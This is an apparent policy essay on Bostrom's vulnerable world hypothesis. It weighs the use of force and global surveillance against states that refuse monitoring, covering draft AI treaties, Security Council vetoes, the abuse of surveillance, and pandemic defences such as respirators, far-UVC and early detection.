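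In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of this information came from an Iraqi defector in Germany. The CIA did not interview him until after the invasion, and he later admitted that he had lied. UN inspectors were already working in Iraq and had found no such laboratories, but they had to leave days before the war began. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no biological weapons stockpiles or mobile laboratories. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

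Whether force would save more lives than it takes depends heavily on the technology. With the harder technology, the democracy's existing measures leave about a one in 20,000 risk of a successful attack over fifty years. If such an attack would kill half of humanity, that is about 200,000 expected deaths, and a war as deadly as the one in Iraq could easily kill as many people as it was meant to save. With the easier technology, the same country would have a 39 per cent chance of producing a catastrophe, and the case for force would be far stronger, as long as the attacking states had made their own monitoring almost perfect.

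Bombing can destroy a uranium plant, but it would not create the missing monitoring system, which needs officials, courts and software that work every day. The attackers would have to occupy the country or install a government willing to run the system. Occupying a country of 10 million would take 200,000 soldiers by the US Army's rule of thumb of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. The war could also destroy existing controls and let looters into places that store uranium or viruses. In 2003 looters at Iraq's main nuclear site emptied barrels of uranium compounds and took the barrels home to store water.

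A poor state might be easier to invade, but governing it afterward would be no easier, and its government would probably have accepted help. An attack on a nuclear-armed great power could kill more people than the misuse it was meant to prevent.

### How draft AI agreements treat outsiders

Recent proposals to restrict AI also have to deal with states that refuse. The most detailed is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published that November. It concerns AI far more intelligent than people, which they believe would probably cause human extinction. It is not aimed at individuals who misuse AI, though they expect a halt to reduce misuse too. They share Bostrom's central premise that a single success anywhere would endanger everybody.

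The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. Countries outside it could not own or operate unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. They would also have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in non-member countries.

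A member accused by another would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The draft allows "Protective Actions" against both members and outsiders. A member with credible evidence that a country is developing superintelligence should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail or time is short, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres. It must publish its reasons and state what would make it stop, and it must not use the attack to take territory or change the government. Other members agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents, the Stuxnet computer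 worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

These limits are more careful than anything that governed the attacks on Sudan or Iraq. They are also easier to respect when the target is a large data centre, which an attacker can locate and disable. Someone misusing a small model at home offers no such target. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once running a model is enough to cause catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive controls than those in their draft. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Their proposal therefore permits air strikes but does not include the surveillance that Bostrom's scenario might require.

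Finke considers a less demanding agreement, in which NATO members and China limit the computing power for training AI but some countries with a weaker AI industry stay out. He expects the members to press these countries to join, but also plans for the possibility that they still refuse. An outsider might obtain enough chips to catch up, and developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so he recommends letting members leave on four months' notice to stay ahead. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition makes sure that the departing state cannot pursue superintelligence.

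Finke's exit clause would be useless for the technology in Bostrom's pandemic example. If one country refuses to monitor its people, a neighbour gains nothing by ending its own monitoring, because that only adds potential attackers. So the complying states have a reason to keep monitoring, but they cannot threaten to abandon the system if the refusing state will not join.

### Enforcement against the enforcers

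The five permanent members of the Security Council could require every other country to monitor its people while vetoing any measure against themselves. These five countries have about a quarter of the world's people. If they monitored nobody and every other country stopped all its attackers, the chance of at least one successful attack with the harder technology in fifty years would still be about 18 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent from an unmonitored democracy of 10 million people.

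The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if any of the main parties to the agreement reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China said the step was invalid and refused to recognise it. A monitoring requirement could include the same rule, but it would bind a permanent member only if that member agreed in advance to give up the protection of its veto.

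MIRI's draft has a similar weakness. The Executive Council is supposed to review every attack and can punish a member that used force unnecessarily, but its decisions must be unanimous. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept this because both countries' participation is essential. Finke, who assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI systems, thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

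Bostrom also considers bypassing the veto by having one dominant superpower impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. The United States came close to having such power between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, suspecting that the United States would keep its bombs while everyone else submitted to inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The American government did not attack, and its monopoly ended in August 1949.

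A future superpower with a large lead in AI might be more willing to use its position. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few others would have the technology, but the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but if they are right, a superpower might prevent the attack Bostrom fears while creating a different kind of danger.

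The superpower would also have to monitor its own people. If the United States imposed perfect monitoring on every other country but exempted its 340 million residents because of the Fourth Amendment, the harder technology would still pose a risk of about 3 per cent over fifty years, more than thirty times what the unmonitored democracy would add. The United States would then be the refusing state, and the countries it had forced to comply could not enforce the rule against it.

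## Abuse of a global monitoring system, and defence as an alternative

A monitoring system that could find one attacker among a million people could also find a dissident. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, mostly with guns, hunger and forced labour. A world government that caused the deaths of the same share of its people would pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15 per cent of the world's population. A state may therefore refuse monitoring because it fears such abuse, as well as because it values privacy. A rule that no state may impose an enormous risk on people elsewhere would also apply to the governments that build the system.

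### Machinery on standby

Bostrom argues for building the system early because governments move slowly. They would have to explain why they need an agreement, negotiate it and set up institutions to run it. Domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The danger could arrive much faster. In his example, a laboratory publishes a paper and a popular blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. He thinks people could even need protection before they recognise the danger, for example if they deny it.

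Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez to show the drawback of building a monitoring system early and leaving it on standby. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and any later government would inherit them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system for totalitarian rule.

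Keeping the system on standby also has practical problems. Nobody could know that an unused system was 99.9 per cent reliable, so its operators would have to keep testing it on real people. The cameras would also miss anything done before they were switched on. If growing a virus took months and the warning came hours before the attack, they would miss everyone who had already finished growing one. Officials who took the danger seriously would have a good argument for leaving the cameras on.

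A standby system can monitor mainly equipment rather than people. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" for AI before anyone decides to use it. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development. Their reasoning is the same as Bostrom's, but the switch would mainly monitor specialised chips and the places that house them, so a government that took control of it could not use it to listen to conversations at home. They still rate the risk of harmful values or institutions becoming permanent as medium in this scenario.

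### A world authority without rivals

A Vietnamese invasion removed the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. A world government would have no neighbours that could remove it. Bostrom describes it as a single point of failure, because if it adopted a harmful ideology or came under the control of a special interest, its rulers might never let anyone try an alternative and show that it was better.

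A monitoring requirement would not necessarily create such a government, because some 190 states could each run their own system to a common standard. This would make a worldwide dictatorship less likely, but it would help every existing dictatorship find its opponents. Those opponents could still flee abroad, as long as some country would take them and did not share its data with the government they had left.

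A refusing state would have some value to the rest of the world, as a refuge and as a way for people elsewhere to see how a society without mass surveillance was doing. With the harder technology in the earlier calculation, where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an unmonitored democracy of 10 million people adds a risk of about one in 1,000 over fifty years. Some people might accept that risk to preserve an alternative to mass surveillance. With the easy technology, the same refusal would probably lead to a catastrophe that the refuge would not survive.

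Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, doubts that a world state would prevent catastrophes even if nobody captured it. He argues that governments often can solve a problem but have no motive to. Most could tax carbon emissions or stop subsidising farming that drains aquifers, but they don't, because organised groups benefit from the existing policies and each taxpayer hardly notices the cost. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people, and each voter would have even less influence.

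Tabarrok also expects this government to make the world more dangerous. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would treat dissent as a threat and find groups to blame for its failures. It would hold back inventions that might create rival centres of power, including some that could protect people. It would want the most powerful weapons for itself. Bostrom does suggest that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking a ban.

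The comparison with subsidies probably makes governments look worse than they would be at this task. Farm subsidies don't threaten ministers' lives, but an engineered pandemic would, unless they had a vaccine that they kept from everyone else. His prediction about dissent also assumes that the state must hold absolute power for ever. Governments could instead monitor a few activities unusually closely during a dangerous period and stop when better protection arrived. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, and he does not recommend building the whole system.

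But equipment installed for a narrow purpose could be used for others. Software that recognises someone growing a virus could be updated to recognise someone printing a leaflet. The privacy-preserving designs described earlier would make such a change harder, but mostly while the people in charge wanted to prevent it. Laboratory licences are much safer in this respect because a tyrant would learn little from them about the political opposition.

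### Surveillance that creates enemies

Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want to attack, known as the "apocalyptic residual". Ćirković, who named the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a fictional scientist radicalised by political violence, warns of a vicious circle. Governments strengthen surveillance to stop these people, which gradually makes society more totalitarian, and the repression makes more people want to attack. The risk grows in proportion to their number, giving governments a reason to watch everyone more closely.

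Part of this has empirical support. The political scientists James Walsh and James Piazza found in 2010 that countries whose governments tortured, killed or imprisoned people for political reasons tended to suffer more terrorism. This does not show that cameras alone would have the same effect. The finding also concerns ordinary terrorism, and most terrorists have political aims that the end of civilization would not serve. The circle is therefore more plausible where surveillance leads to arrests and beatings than where it means a DNA company checking an order.

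Ćirković recommends two measures that need no mass surveillance. One is to oppose totalitarian movements and help people leave them. The other is to map which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can foresee dangerous ones and avoid developing them. A good map would weaken the timing argument by giving governments years of warning. It would also be useful to an attacker, so its makers would have to keep parts of it secret. And it might miss the surprising discoveries that worry Bostrom most.

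### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to how people in this debate use the language of security. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something valuable, usually a nation, faces a threat to its existence. In 2020, Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, proposed replacing the nation with humanity. Hobson and Corry reply that humanity cannot speak for itself, so some particular group will decide what it needs. They fear that powerful states would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

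This is a fair description of how a monitoring requirement might work. The Security Council's permanent members could veto a judgment against themselves, even though the phrase "delinquent member of the international community" suggests a verdict by everyone. Still, powerful states can describe a real danger in self-serving terms, so the objection does not show how large the danger is. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That answers them if the people who measure the threat are honest, but their objection is mainly about whether those people can be trusted.

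Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is close and has an identifiable cause, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that could someday lead to harm. Emergency measures against an army can stop when it withdraws, but no event will clearly mark the end of the risk that someone may discover an easy way to kill millions.

### Whether emergency surveillance ends

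American surveillance since the 1970s is a useful test of Bostrom's hope that safeguards would hold. He argues that a well-designed system, started at a calm time, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism because frightened governments would otherwise build a worse one in a crisis. The United States had something like this. In 1978, after a Senate investigation found that the intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and other Americans, Congress required the government by law to get a special court's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps in the country. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to bypass that court.

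Journalists revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of the same surveillance under a provision called Section 702. This lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual warrant, and they collect some Americans' messages in the process. Congress attached an expiry date and then renewed the provision in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

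The expiry date began to matter in 2026, when Republican defections in April defeated renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress passed two short extensions instead, the second for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). The House failed to pass another on 11 June before leaving for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Opposition came from both parties (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). People disagree about what a lapse means in practice (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026), partly because the court's existing approvals can remain valid for up to a year after the law expires.

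Governments have given up other powers completely, though often late. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in September 1939 and kept them until 1952, more than six years after the war ended. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001 and stopped in November 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme. An official oversight board had found no case in which those records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

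Contact-tracing apps used during the Covid-19 pandemic had a better record. Britain and Germany both shut theirs down in 2023. Singapore's government had promised to use its app's data only for tracing contacts, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. It later limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes, and closed the system after the pandemic eased.

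These are only a few well-known cases, and most come from democracies. They suggest that emergency surveillance can end when the emergency visibly ends, when somebody exposes what officials are doing, or when legislators have to vote to continue it. When the danger has no obvious end, surveillance can be renewed repeatedly, as in France, where the government declares a serious threat to national security by decree each year so that it can keep requiring general data retention. A monitoring requirement aimed at a permanent technology would be closer to the French case than to the Covid apps. An expiry date would help, but legislators would be reluctant to let the requirement lapse if the recipe for a pandemic was still on the internet.

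Better defences could make monitoring unnecessary. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes when a later technology makes it reasonably cheap to keep the harm within acceptable limits. Governments could write into law that monitoring must stop once they have enough protective equipment and have shown that it works.

### Protecting people after a release

Unlike monitoring, defence does not need the refusing state's consent. A country can stockpile masks and clean the air in its own buildings whether or not a neighbour monitors its own citizens. These measures protect against attackers from any country, and also against natural diseases and laboratory accidents.

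GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) describes two worst-case scenarios that defences would have to handle. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, attackers release a lethal and very contagious disease in several travel hubs, and essential services break down because workers are afraid to leave home. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a disease spreads with few symptoms and does severe harm years later, somewhat like an airborne HIV. Masks could let power station staff keep working during a Wildfire pandemic, but people wouldn't know to wear them while a Stealth pandemic was spreading.

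Early detection is therefore essential against a stealthy disease. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. In *The four pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets a target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have been infected. If cases doubled every three days, this would mean detecting it when about 0.1 per cent of people had been infected. He thinks initial programmes could do this for less than about $100 million a year.

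In the same simple model, a single case would become 8.2 million, or 0.1 per cent of the world's population, in about 69 days, and everyone would be infected about 30 days later. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the calculation shows how little time a warning might leave.

A state that refuses surveillance safeguards could leave a gap in this network if it also declined to look for outbreaks. Other countries could partly fill the gap by testing arriving passengers and aircraft wastewater, as the United States already does. The licensing democracy would have little reason to decline, because a pooled sewage sample contains traces of thousands of people, and laboratories can look for pathogens in it without identifying any of them.

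Once people know about a disease, masks can protect those who have to go out. A mask's protection factor is the ratio between the particles in the surrounding air and those the wearer breathes in, so a factor of 100 means that 99 per cent are kept out. *The four pillars* gives these approximate figures:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
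| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Reusable rubber respirator with filters | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Full suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

Snyder-Beattie favours reusable rubber respirators. Studies suggest that between 12 and 45 million people would have to keep working outside their homes to stop American infrastructure from collapsing. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. The US government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024. Equipping the same share of the world's population would take nearly a billion respirators and about $48 billion, roughly what Bostrom's universal monitoring would cost every two weeks. The respirators would need replacing after perhaps five to ten years in storage.

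If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter out 99 per cent of particles in each direction, the healthy one inhales about one ten-thousandth of the usual amount. Few diseases could spread under those conditions, but people have to take masks off to eat and sleep. Suppose each case would normally infect ten others, one of them at home. Even with perfect masks everywhere else, each case would still infect one more person, which is enough to keep the disease going. People therefore also need clean air indoors.

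One defence is far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs but hardly penetrates skin. *Exploring far-UVC* cites a study in which the light cleaned the air as effectively as replacing all the air in a room 184 times an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend at least five air changes an hour, and operating theatres need about 20. Lamps cost about $500 to $2,500 each.

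The effect on an actual epidemic is much less certain. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, by the donor advisers Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light of all kinds could cut airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent. If each case infected three others, all through the air, a cut of 75 per cent would end the outbreak, while a cut of 30 per cent would only slow it. According to the analysis, far-UVC is probably safe, but its effects on eyes, ozone and indoor pollution need more research. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) says hospitals have been slow to adopt far-UVC, partly because the regulations are unclear and there are no standard guidelines for safety and performance. Ordinary air filters do a similar job and may be cheaper, though they can be noisy.

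Vaccines would be the last defence to arrive. Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* points out that scientists can now design a vaccine in a day but cannot run a human trial against a virus that has not yet infected anyone. In 2020, almost 11 months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country. Several governments have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. In the simple model above, a disease that doubled every three days would infect the whole world in 99 days, so even a vaccine that met this goal would arrive too late unless masks and clean air had slowed the disease first.

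A society also has to keep food, water and electricity flowing in the meantime. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their strategy "deterrence by resilience", because an attack is less attractive if it would achieve little. This may work even on some of the apocalyptic residual, who want to succeed even though they do not fear punishment.

### How far defence could replace monitoring

Snyder-Beattie's team believes its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. The estimate comes from people who want to carry out the plan, but it can be used as a working assumption. For the harder technology, screening DNA orders and arresting attackers at the first alarm cut the chance of a successful attack in fifty years from 56 to about 20 per cent. If defence then contained half of the remaining attacks, the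 chance of a catastrophe would be about 11 per cent.

Universal monitoring could reduce that 11 per cent almost to zero. But anyone who thought it had more than an 11 per cent chance of producing an equally terrible tyranny over the same fifty years would have reason to reject it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Still, each improvement in defence weakens the case for surveillance, because it reduces the danger that surveillance could prevent without reducing the danger of tyranny.

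Defence could have a larger advantage against the easy technology. Monitoring has to stop every attacker separately, so a system that is 90 per cent reliable would let through 820 of the world's 8,200 attackers. A defence that works against a particular pathogen may work every time somebody releases it. If all the attackers used the same pathogen and the defence had a 90 per cent chance of working against it, the risk would fall from near certainty to 10 per cent. This is the favourable case, because attackers who knew about the defence would look for a pathogen that defeated it.

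Barnett and Scher are pessimistic for that reason. They expect biological weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against, and they think a strategy based on defence alone would have to succeed in every relevant field. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) supports heavy investment in AI for detection and treatment, but says no single measure can close the gaps that open AI models and disguised DNA sequences create.

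Tabarrok is more optimistic. He argues that nearly every dangerous technology probably has an antidote, and that faster progress across all fields would make it more likely that the antidote is found in time. But the antidote must also be deployed, and billions of people would need masks, clean air or vaccines against a virus that an attacker may need to release only once. Faster progress helps only if governments also pay for production and distribution, and Tabarrok doubts that they do this kind of task well.

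Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, would be particularly hard to defend against. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and in the worst case they could persist in soil and dust and kill plants and animals as well as people. *The four pillars* acknowledges that a mask with a protection factor of 100 might then be too weak outdoors, because masking infected people would not stop bacteria spreading from contaminated land. Buildings would need filtered air and sterile surfaces. Finland and Switzerland have shelters designed to withstand biological threats, but these could hold only about 0.2 per cent of the world's people. Snyder-Beattie wants researchers to test whether households could use ordinary materials to seal their homes and filter the air within two weeks.

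### Whether the definition rules defence out

A defender of Bostrom could reply that his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability covers only technologies that make devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition. If masks and vaccines would prevent devastation in that condition, the technology is not a Type-1 vulnerability.

Tabarrok objects that surveillance then becomes necessary only because the definition assumes it. He is largely right, because the definition excludes every case in which ordinary defences are enough. The remaining cases will therefore seem to require stronger policing or global governance. Defining the term this way is harmless, but it does not show whether any real technology fits the definition. It also does not guarantee that surveillance would work in the remaining cases, since a technology could be so easy to use that monitoring failed too.

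Under this definition, whether a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability also depends on how well prepared the world is. The same engineered virus might be a Type-1 vulnerability if the world had no stockpiled respirators, but an ordinary emergency if it had a billion of them and a good warning system. Governments that call a technology a Type-1 vulnerability and demand surveillance from a reluctant state should therefore have to show that affordable defences would not be enough. Bostrom himself recommends work on outbreak monitoring, public health and air filtration, but warns that these measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

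His wording about the refusing state is stricter, because it allows "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent malicious use, and a mask does not prevent anyone from releasing a virus. But the duty exists to protect people in other countries, and they are just as safe if the virus cannot spread as they would be if nobody released it. The licensing democracy could therefore fairly offer defence as part of its equivalent safeguards. For example, it could pay for respirators in countries that cannot afford them, since its refusal puts their people at risk too.

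No amount of money would make that offer work against every weapon. In the "easy nukes" story, the weapon is an explosion, and masks and vaccines would not protect the people near it. Tabarrok suggests stronger buildings and more scattered settlements, which would mean rebuilding most of the world's cities after the danger had appeared. A state that wanted to rely on defence would have to show that it worked against the particular technology and would reach people in the poorest countries in time.
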